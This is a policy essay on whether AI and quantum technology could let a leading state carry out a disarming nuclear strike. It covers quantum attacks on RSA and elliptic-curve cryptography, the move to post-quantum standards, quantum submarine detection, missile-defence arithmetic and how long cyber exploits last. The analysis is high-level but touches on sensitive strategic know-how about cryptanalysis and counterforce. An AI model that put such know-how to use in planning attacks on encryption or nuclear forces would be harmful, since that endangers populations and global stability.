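The smallest machine in the table may not be the first that anyone can build. The cat-qubit figures assume that a qubit can go about a century without the type of error the design leaves uncorrected, which Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge is far longer than anything measured so far. If the interval were an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits on a simple grid may well be easier to build than 100,000 with the connections the Pinnacle design requires.

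Existing machines are much smaller. As of March 2026, the largest error-corrected computations with atoms used up to 500 qubits, according to Cain and colleagues. Another experiment had trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a September result in which the company Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, using a code that can detect errors but not correct them. By December, a machine had completed a 15-minute calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits, according to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026). The elliptic-curve attack in Babbush and colleagues' paper needs 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits.

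Quantum computers also need to become much more reliable. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, gives the record-low failure rate of Quantinuum's Helios processor as 0.0005 per cent. If that rate applied to each of 70 million Toffoli gates, a single attack would suffer about 350 errors, and one can be enough to spoil the answer. Splitting the attack into shorter runs lowers the reliability required. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, divide it into 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The largest run, measured as qubits multiplied by gates, is about a quarter the size of an earlier design's, but the total work is almost nine times as great. A state with a mediocre machine and plenty of time might accept the extra work.

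Estimates of the qubits required have fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades, according to Cain and colleagues, and much of the progress came from better mathematics. A leader in AI could speed this up. Sharma and Lau borrow techniques from another team that used a language model to search for more efficient circuits, and Babbush and colleagues note that AI has accelerated the search for error-correcting codes. Such improvements are also easy to hide. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist, so that others could verify the resources needed without learning the method. A government would have no reason to publish even that much. Somebody still has to build the machine, though, and as of December 2026 no publicly known machine comes close to breaking RSA-2048.

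### Reading old secrets and forging live orders

An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing this, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026). The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed that data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to switch to safer encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. A navy that wants its patrol records to stay secret for 20 years, and needs five years to change its systems, should already worry about a quantum computer that is 24 years away.

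Old secrets would help a disarming strike only if they described something that had not changed. Last year's submarine positions would be useless, but the layout of a bunker, the design of a radio network, the habits of a submarine force or the rules for delegating launch authority may stay the same for decades. Decryption would also be slow, so an intelligence agency would have to choose carefully what to read. Modern systems tend to create a new key for each conversation, and at 18 to 23 minutes per key, one machine of the kind Babbush and colleagues describe would recover about 60 to 80 keys a day. Sharing some of the work among several keys could raise that number.

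Forging a digital signature, which proves who sent a message, is useful only while the recipient still accepts that type of signature. Recording old traffic therefore does not help, and the attacker needs the quantum computer while the vulnerable system is still in service. But a signing key may stay in use for years, which gives even a slow machine time to break it. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, built from superconducting circuits or photons, from slow ones that use atoms or ions. An attacker who breaks a key in ten days can forge software updates from then on, but reading a conversation in time to influence a battle requires a fast machine.

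A lagging state therefore has to respond to the two dangers differently. New encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, so the state has to change what those messages described, by moving equipment or rewriting procedures. It can prevent forgery completely by replacing its digital signatures before the leader's quantum computer is ready. If it thinks the leader may already have one, it may also begin to distrust genuine orders sent electronically.

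### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist attacks by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Such methods already protect some internet traffic, but government systems are slower to change. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole transition. This transition protects only American systems. If the United States is the leader, its rivals' vulnerability depends on their own programmes, and China only began inviting proposals for its next generation of algorithms in February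 2025.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American military and classified networks to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that equipment bought without this protection could later require expensive hardware replacement. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar appeals from British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies.

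The immediate cause was AI. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the systems and that the discoveries do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

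Anthropic had also published an attack aimed at the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save time and space, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the attack exploits. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside experts who saw the results in advance, explains that the attack requires a large quantum computer and, at the sizes people use, far more computation than the best known attacks, which were already impractical. The result matters because it shows that making the keys larger adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack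 does not break lattice cryptography.

The outside group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but still recommends continuing the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old systems. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly. The last recommendation is the hardest for armed forces, whose radios and satellites may stay in service for decades.

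A mathematical discovery would create a more dangerous temporary lead than a slowly growing quantum computer. The discovery can come without warning, and if it works on ordinary computers, its discoverer can use it the same day. It also loses its value quickly once disclosed, because victims can change their algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government and outside experts about their findings, but a state that made the same discovery might keep it secret for as long as possible.

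### Can quantum sensors find submarines?

Small Wars Journal's *Quantum Power Parity* (2026) predicts that quantum sensors will reveal previously undetectable signatures almost in real time, so hidden forces can no longer rely on concealment. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. Before the last planned American Columbia-class submarine went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. This thought experiment assumes that research can keep extending the range at which submarines are detectable, which physics makes difficult.

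A quantum magnetometer measures magnetic fields with atoms, which behave like tiny magnets and wobble at a rate that depends on the field around them. A laser reads the rate. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. Along the line of the hull's magnetism it is

*B* = (μ₀ / 2π) × *m* / *r*³,

where *m* is the magnetic strength of the submarine, *r* the distance, and μ₀ a constant of nature. If *m* is 100,000 ampere-square metres, a plausible value for a large steel vessel, the distortion is 20 nanotesla at 100 metres, 0.02 at one kilometre and 0.00002 at ten. The Earth's own field is around 50,000 nanotesla. Because of the cube, a sensor a thousand times as sensitive can detect the same submarine from only ten times as far away.

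Even that assumes there is no background magnetic noise. Solar activity can shift the Earth's field by several nanotesla, and moving seawater, seabed rocks and the aircraft carrying the sensor all produce magnetic fields too. The best quantum magnetometers can already measure fields much weaker than these disturbances, so greater sensitivity alone would mostly measure the noise more precisely. Using several sensors to subtract the shared background should help, as should AI that recognises the shape of a submarine's signal. Navies have used older magnetic detectors since the Second World War, mainly to pinpoint submarines already located by other means.

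Search area is the other limit. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour, with a sensor that could detect a submarine up to one kilometre away on either side, would cover 800 square kilometres an hour. It would take 5,000 hours to cover a patrol area of four million square kilometres once, and the submarine would keep moving during the search. Two hundred such aircraft could finish in about a day. Magnetic search is much more practical in a strait or outside a port, where the searcher knows roughly where to look. A state with many cheap drones might watch such places continuously, which would be worst for a country with few submarines and one narrow route to the open sea.

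Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising. A quantum gravimeter drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses lasers to split and recombine the wave associated with each one. The interference pattern shows how fast the atoms fell. The instrument responds to nearby mass, but a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the gravity around it. The small remaining effect comes from the uneven distribution of mass inside the hull. For a 17,000-tonne submarine whose centre of mass lies half a metre below that of the displaced water, this effect changes gravity 100 metres away by about one part in ten billion. Quantum gravimeters aboard ships have reached a precision of roughly one part in a million, so they would have to become ten thousand times more precise to detect it.

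Field trials of quantum sensors have worked best on targets that do not move. In 2022 researchers at the University of Birmingham used a quantum sensor to find a two-metre tunnel about a metre underground. Ships and aircraft have carried quantum gravimeters to survey the Earth's gravity. None of these trials located a submarine on patrol. Detecting a tunnel from directly above, with time to repeat the measurement, is weak evidence that a quantum sensor could find a moving vessel from kilometres away.

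Navigation is a better use for the same instruments. An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and adds up every acceleration and turn, so small errors accumulate until the crew can check their position another way. Quantum accelerometers and gyroscopes could slow that drift. A vehicle can also find its position by comparing the magnetic or gravitational field around it with a stored map. In 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL reported flights in which quantum magnetometers and magnetic maps gave more accurate positions than a high-grade inertial system. Such methods do not depend on satellites and are very hard to jam from a distance.

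Quantum navigation probably helps the defender. A missile submarine that always knows its position has less reason to come near the surface for a satellite fix, and troops and aircraft that can navigate without satellites are harder to split up. But it also helps an attacker, whose missiles could find their targets even after the enemy had jammed satellite navigation. Krause and colleagues expect that quantum navigation would eventually make China's military network more effective. They also note that there is little public information about what the PLA plans to do with quantum technology, which leaves rivals free to assume the worst.

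### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution uses single particles of light, photons, to create a shared secret key. In the most familiar version, the sender encodes random bits in the orientation of each photon and the receiver measures them. An eavesdropper who intercepts the photons disturbs some of them, because nobody can measure an unknown quantum state without risking a change to it. The two sides compare a sample of their bits and discard the key if they find too many errors. Otherwise they use it to encrypt messages with an ordinary symmetric cipher. Later advances in computing cannot uncover the exchanged key, so the key exchange is safe against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks.

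Quantum key distribution protects only the exchange of the key. An intruder in the computer at either end can still read the message before encryption or after decryption. The two sides must also prove their identities to each other, which requires either a secret they already share or a conventional digital signature. An enemy can stop communication by cutting the cable or blinding the receiver. The equipment also stops producing keys when it detects an eavesdropper, which can make matters worse for a state worried about losing contact with its forces.

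Distance also limits quantum communication. A good optical fibre loses about a fifth of a decibel of light per kilometre, so one photon in a hundred survives a journey of 100 kilometres and only one in ten billion survives 500. Ordinary amplifiers cannot help because they would disturb the photons, as an eavesdropper does. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai, about 2,000 kilometres long, therefore uses 32 intermediate stations that receive a key and pass it on. Anyone who controls one of these stations can read the keys. Satellites cover longer distances but lose photons in the atmosphere and depend on fixed ground stations. Neither fibre nor satellite links can serve a submarine deep underwater.

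The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution for American national security systems. It objects that the technology needs special equipment and trusted relay stations, and that the link is easy to block. It prefers post-quantum cryptography, which runs on existing networks. China has invested far more in quantum key distribution than the United States has. Krause and colleagues say China is the only power with access to a quantum satellite and has made impressive progress on repeaters between ground stations. They expect a rudimentary Chinese quantum internet to frustrate American and allied intelligence agencies. They consider Russia's quantum capabilities rudimentary and unlikely to have strategic effects.

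Quantum key distribution adds only a little secrecy, because strong symmetric encryption already prevents rivals from reading well-protected messages and post-quantum cryptography can do the same for many more users. It also does nothing to shield an attacker from retaliation. An article in Small Wars Journal therefore overstates its effect in arguing that a state protected by it would find a first strike more tempting, while a rival unable to intercept that state's communications would become less certain of its intentions and more aggressive. The ground stations and satellites could create a different problem if nuclear commanders came to depend on them, because they would be visible targets and conventional forces might use them too.

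| Technology | Effect on command links | Effect on hidden forces | Maturity in late 2026 | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Could reveal recorded traffic and forge RSA or elliptic-curve signatures; little threat to long symmetric keys | Indirect, through old records of bases, patrols and procedures | 70 logical qubits in use; an attack takes about 1,200 or more | Post-quantum cryptography, keys delivered by courier, algorithms that are easy to replace |
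| Quantum magnetometers | None directly | Could help detect submarines at short range, mostly in straits and near ports | Field trials for mapping and navigation | Reducing the hull's magnetism, keeping to deep and open water |
| Quantum gravimeters | None directly | Signal from a submerged submarine far too weak for present instruments | Working survey instruments | None needed at sea for now |
| Quantum navigation | Lets units keep their position when satellite links fail | Helps submarines stay submerged | Trials on ships and aircraft | Very hard to jam; an enemy would have to attack the vehicle or corrupt its maps |
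| Quantum key distribution | Reveals eavesdropping on fixed links, but not intruders at either end | Very little; cannot reach deep submarines | Working networks in China, including a satellite | Cutting cables, blinding receivers, taking over relay stations |

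## Whether the leader could escape nuclear retaliation

Cutting a rival's command links leaves its weapons intact, and in time the rival will regain contact with them. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To remove the threat for good, the leader would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government that owns them. Seizing them is unrealistic because troops cannot board a submerged submarine. The second premise, that the leader could avoid unacceptable retaliation, therefore holds only if the leader can destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons before the rival regains contact with them, and can shoot down most of what the surviving forces launch.

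### Six requirements and the cost-exchange ratio

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which the online publication AI Frontiers published in June 2026, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that AI could make this possible. The article lists six things an attacker must achieve in the same operation:

1. Suppress launch on warning, either with weapons that arrive very quickly or by disabling the warning system.
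2. Locate every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Locate and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, which requires almost a direct hit on each.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Even a perfect strike was once expected to kill tens of millions of people through fallout.

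Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has kept these goals out of reach. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If the laggard can build another missile for $1 million and the leader needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the leader must spend ten times as much as the laggard and cannot win by building interceptors. But if AI-assisted engineering cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the laggard must spend ten times as much as the leader.

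That reversal would require a hundredfold fall in price, but the article predicts only a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the richer side would have the advantage.

Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic on the article's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales took another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of their costs would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper production and components. Some are plausible, since a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its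 parts may cost only a few thousand. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale calls mass production the main technical uncertainty, because much of what manufacturers know has never been written down and AI cannot easily learn it.

### Hitting silos before they fire

Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to find, and hardening protects them less than it used to. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued that technology was eroding states' ability both to hide their arsenals and to protect them. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), estimates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and, with better guidance, have about a 96 per cent chance now. Against a rival with 300 silos, that improvement would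 reduce the expected number of surviving silos from 63 to 12.

Accuracy also affects the sixth requirement. A warhead's radius of destruction grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the typical miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Press calculates that the typical miss distance of American missiles has halved roughly twice since 1985. Smaller warheads that explode above the ground produce far less fallout, and Pimpale estimates that further gains in accuracy could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The estimate fits remote silos better than bomber bases, many of which are near cities. A 1986 study cited by Pimpale, of an attack on the United States, attributed 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths to strikes on bomber bases and at most 200,000 to strikes on silos, though it assumed much larger warheads.

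Even accurate warheads cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten. Pimpale thinks a government would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a reply. Governments also differ in whether they would try to launch before the warheads arrive. An American official said in 1997 that US policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. Russia and China have been moving towards launch on warning.

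The operation would still be enormous. Pimpale recounts a 2006 model of an American strike on Russia in which Lieber and Press assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 fixed targets.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Because magnetic sensors, including quantum ones, detect submarines only at short range, Pimpale's plan begins with satellites. Synthetic aperture radar combines pulses sent as the satellite moves into one detailed image, which in some conditions can show the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. But the wake fades when a submarine goes slow and deep, lidar needs clear skies, and neither method works through sea ice. The satellites would therefore sight submarines only occasionally, and underwater drones would follow each one after it was sighted.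 AI could let the drones do this on their own, but they would also need a quiet power source that lasts for months, which is a harder problem to solve with software.

Submarines have been trackable before. In the mid-1980s the commander of the US Pacific Fleet believed the Navy knew where every Soviet missile submarine in the region was, thanks to seabed microphones, tapped cables and attack submarines that trailed the Soviet boats. Submarines have since become much quieter. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find even China's, which are noisier than Russia's.

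Most specialists expect submarines to remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examines the technologies that might expose them and finds that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improves detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels in the North Atlantic and the Western Pacific and found that changes in the water will make detection ranges shorter in most areas.

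Stefanick (2025) goes further in *Undersea nuclear forces*, arguing that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. Sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. Russia and China keep their submarines in bastions, nearby seas that their own ships, aircraft and mines can defend, while American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

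Stefanick's argument depends partly on both sides' sensors improving in parallel, which would not happen if one side had a large lead in AI. Forecasts measured in decades also depend on research continuing at roughly its usual pace, and the tenfold acceleration that Pruet and colleagues imagine would shorten those decades to years. The laggard would still have a geographic advantage, because even with better software the leader would have to put drones into waters that the laggard patrols.

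Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines. Radar satellites can already image moving vehicles, and AI can search far more images than human analysts can. *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021) simulated radar constellations and found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. AI might lower the cost, but the paper also found that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat such a system.

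Pimpale accepts that within months a state could cover its launchers' patrol routes with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and build decoys. But optical satellites can see through bare mesh, so the state would have to add fabric. Lasers in orbit might detect leaking exhaust gas, so it would also have to seal the covered routes or run the launchers on electricity. The state would end up with an expensive network of fixed shelters in place of cheap vehicles that could use any road.

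In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested simpler measures, such as making launchers drive faster. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for ten minutes after it was last seen could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres, if the terrain allows, and doubling its speed quadruples that area.

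### Intercepting the missiles that survive

An imperfect attack could still succeed if missile defences stopped the surviving warheads, but existing American defences could not do this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to about 96 per cent, if the shots are independent. At that rate, the 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of them. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

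Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at a cost of roughly $20 billion. They would hit missiles while the engines were still burning, before the missiles released their warheads and decoys. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, includes interceptors of this kind.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, explain why such a system needs so many. Satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so most of them are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. In a simplified version of their model, an interceptor can reach the missile only from within a distance

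*r* = *v*(*b* − *d*),

where *v* is the interceptor's speed, *b* the time the missile's engines burn, and *d* the delay before the interceptor is released. The share of interceptors close enough is roughly (*r*/2*R*)², where *R* is the Earth's radius.

Stein and colleagues think four kilometres a second is the most feasible interceptor speed. After a 45-second delay, such an interceptor could reach a Russian Topol missile, which burns for about 180 seconds, from 540 kilometres away. About one interceptor in 560 would be near enough. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that an adversary could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. Against those, the distance falls to 220 kilometres and the share to about one in 3,350. Of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors, about 180 could reach the Topol and about 30 could reach the faster-burning missile.

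This changes the cost-exchange ratio. For each additional Topol-like missile that the laggard can launch at the same moment from the same place, the leader must put about 560 more interceptors into orbit. At $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $56 million, against $1 million for the missile. Missiles launched far apart are cheaper to counter because different parts of the constellation can intercept them. A submarine's missiles are harder to counter because they are all launched from one place. Even so, 180 interceptors within reach might stop one submarine's missiles if most of the interceptors worked, but Pimpale does not claim that the system could stop an undamaged arsenal.

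The $20 billion price is harder to believe. It allows $200,000 for each interceptor. SpaceX charges $4,200 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch, so $200,000 would put less than 50 kilograms into orbit and leave nothing to pay for the interceptor itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that constellations of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year. Stein and colleagues also judge that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

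### Why near-perfect odds are not enough

Suppose the laggard has 12 submarines at sea, and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. If the chance for each rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 12 is 89 per cent. If the laggard instead has 100 mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent.

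| Weapons | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Chance that no more than one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 submarines | 95% | 54% | 88% |
| 12 submarines | 99% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 launchers | 99% | 37% | 74% |
| 100 launchers | 99.9% | 90% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that the leader could be sure of stopping everything that one submarine fired. In the first row, this missile defence would raise the leader's chance of escaping retaliation from 54 to 88 per cent.

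No one has demonstrated a 95 per cent success rate against submarines. Asia Times cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, on the claim in Chinese articles that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Black and Kaushal point out that this would require several layers of connected sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on how each type of submarine sounds. Even if the claim were true, China's chance of destroying 12 submarines would be only slightly better than even.

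Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a 95 per cent effective strike would be a huge gamble. If that means destroying 95 per cent of a 500-warhead arsenal, 25 warheads survive. If it means a 95 per cent chance of destroying every warhead, the leading state accepts a one-in-twenty chance of losing cities. Strategists disagree about how much risk is enough to deter. According to Press, optimists think that even a small chance of retaliation against a couple of cities will stop most rational leaders, while pessimists want retaliation to be certain because deterrence has to work on desperate leaders too. Nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when designing their own forces. The optimists' view better fits North Korea, whose small arsenal, Fearon notes, makes it quite secure against invasion by far stronger countries.

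The multiplication assumes that the attacker must deal with each weapon separately, which isn't true if the weapons share a command network. If all 12 submarines need an order that travels through one network, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of disabling the network has the same chance of cutting off all of them, compared with a 54 per cent chance of sinking them all. The same attack might also cut off the launchers and silos. The network is therefore the most attractive target in the force, even though the effect is temporary.

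Pre-set orders to retaliate restore the protection. British prime ministers write a letter for each missile submarine, telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A submarine with such orders can still retaliate if the network fails, so the attacker has to sink it. The chance of success against 12 submarines then falls back to 54 per cent. If only some carry such orders and the attacker cannot tell which, it must hunt them all. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system addressed the same problem by allowing launch authority to pass to a bunker if nobody could reach the leadership. Fearon adds that crews could program missiles before launch to need no further contact, but acknowledges the danger of doing so.

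The chances of sinking each submarine can be linked for other reasons too. If the attacker relies on one new sensor to find the submarines, a flaw in it spares the whole fleet. In the extreme case, a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine would mean a 95 per cent chance of sinking all 12 and a 5 per cent chance of sinking none. Complete success is then more likely than if each sinking were independent, but failure leaves all 12 submarines able to fire far more missiles than missile defence could handle.

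### Decoys, sensor data and plans that nobody can test

A disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, combining readings from many instruments into a single picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that sensor fusion may be computationally intractable, meaning that the number of steps grows so quickly that no computer, even a quantum one, could finish in time. Decoys and other deception can make the problem as hard as the defender likes.

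If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are 20!, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, ways to pair their readings, but efficient methods can find the best pairing without trying them all. With a third sensor, the number of combinations rises to about 6 × 10³⁶, and no known method finds the best match efficiently in every case. However, an attacker may not need the best match. Computers often find good approximate solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case, and more capable AI could find better ones. Geist's argument therefore works better as a reason to build decoys, which push the attacker towards the hardest cases, than as a general guarantee.

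A lack of information limits an attacker more firmly than a lack of computing power. If no sensor has detected a submarine, an AI has no data on it to analyse. Fearon makes a related point about randomisation. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose between two patrol routes, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice before the order goes out. An attacker could still find the submarine later, but could not prepare by learning the commander's habits.

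Fearon's most durable objection is that nobody can test a disarming strike. It would be a single operation with thousands of uncertain steps, against an opponent trying to make them fail. The attacker could test individual sensors and missiles and simulate the rest. But the simulation would depend on assumptions about the enemy's hidden forces, and AI could make it more detailed without anyone knowing whether it had become more accurate. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and doubts that the president would accept this without question.

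Even a leader confident that it could deal with a rival's missiles would have to consider other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance, weapons on the seabed and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Pimpale treats Poseidon as a minor threat because nobody has confirmed that it works. But the leader could not be sure that it doesn't work, and would have to estimate the chances without being able to test it.

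Uncertainty also affects the laggard. Press observes that even sceptics about AI accept that it will make the operators of nuclear forces less confident that their weapons would survive. The leader may doubt that its strike would succeed while the laggard doubts that its own forces would survive one.

### Which replies depend on having time

Winter-Levy compares how fast progress in AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. Some objections to Pimpale's case depend more than others on how fast those states adapt.

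Even if the laggard does not adapt, the leader cannot fully test a disarming attack in advance, and physics limits what its sensors can detect. The laggard can randomise patrols just by changing its procedures. Standing orders to retaliate, if issued before the attack, also survive large progress in AI, because a sealed letter on a submarine has no connection an intruder could use. Some weapons may still be vulnerable, but these protections make it very hard for the leader to be confident of destroying all of them.

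Decoys, isolated networks and new delivery systems work only if the laggard has already built them. Pimpale expects a state with a sufficient AI lead to take two to four years to build a system that can track submarines, and three to five years to build missile defences. Covering launcher routes would take the laggard a few months, so it could probably finish in time. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even if AI did most of the design work. If the existing fleet became detectable, it would have to rely on new tactics, such as hiding under ice or staying close to friendly warships, until better submarines arrived.

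The laggard's time to respond also depends on whether it notices the danger. Thousands of interceptors in orbit are impossible to hide, but Winter-Levy warns that a state could use AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects, without building anything visible. Such an advance could expose launchers before their owner began to cover the roads they use.

Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version of the strike, because the launchers would be in known garrisons and most submarines in port. But the plan also depends on missile defence, which would make surprise difficult to achieve. A laggard that watched the leader deploy 100,000 interceptors would have years to move its launchers out of their garrisons and send more of its submarines to sea.

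## How long a lead in these technologies would last

The third premise is that the laggard would soon match the leader's new capability or learn to counter it. A military advantage is perishable if it decays with time, use or disclosure. Knowing about a flaw in a rival's radio network that the rival hasn't discovered is a very perishable advantage, because a single software update can remove the flaw. A lead in AI may last longer, but the leader benefits only if it turns that lead into working weapons before the laggard catches up.

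### Why advantages decay

Cyber capabilities exploit software flaws, and they decay as people repair those flaws. A victim may discover a flaw after an attack, or the software's maker may fix it before anyone has used it. The damage also fades as the victim restores its links. In *A matter of time*, Smeets distinguishes the two problems by calling a cyberweapon transitory if it loses its ability to cause harm, whether or not the harm itself is temporary. For a disarming strike to work, the flaws must stay open until the attack, and the links must stay down until the leading state has destroyed its rival's weapons.

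A laggard can also copy what the leader has made, steal it, or wait until it becomes cheap. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same performance about eleven months later. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These are the costs of using a model that somebody has already developed, so their fall helps imitators more than pioneers.

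A rival can sometimes counter a lead without matching the technology behind it. For example, it can hide mobile launchers from satellites under mesh and fabric, even if it could never build such satellites itself. The Modern War Institute therefore expects decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces to be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

### How long cyber exploits stay useful

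An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that one group of researchers gathered between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit remained usable for 6.9 years after its flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, so an attacker cannot reliably choose the durable ones to stockpile.

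Other evidence suggests that exploits don't last as long. Those that the group had bought from third parties lasted 1.4 years on average. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND data set is small. The data set also measures how often flaws become public, and a rival intelligence service that finds a flaw may keep it secret.

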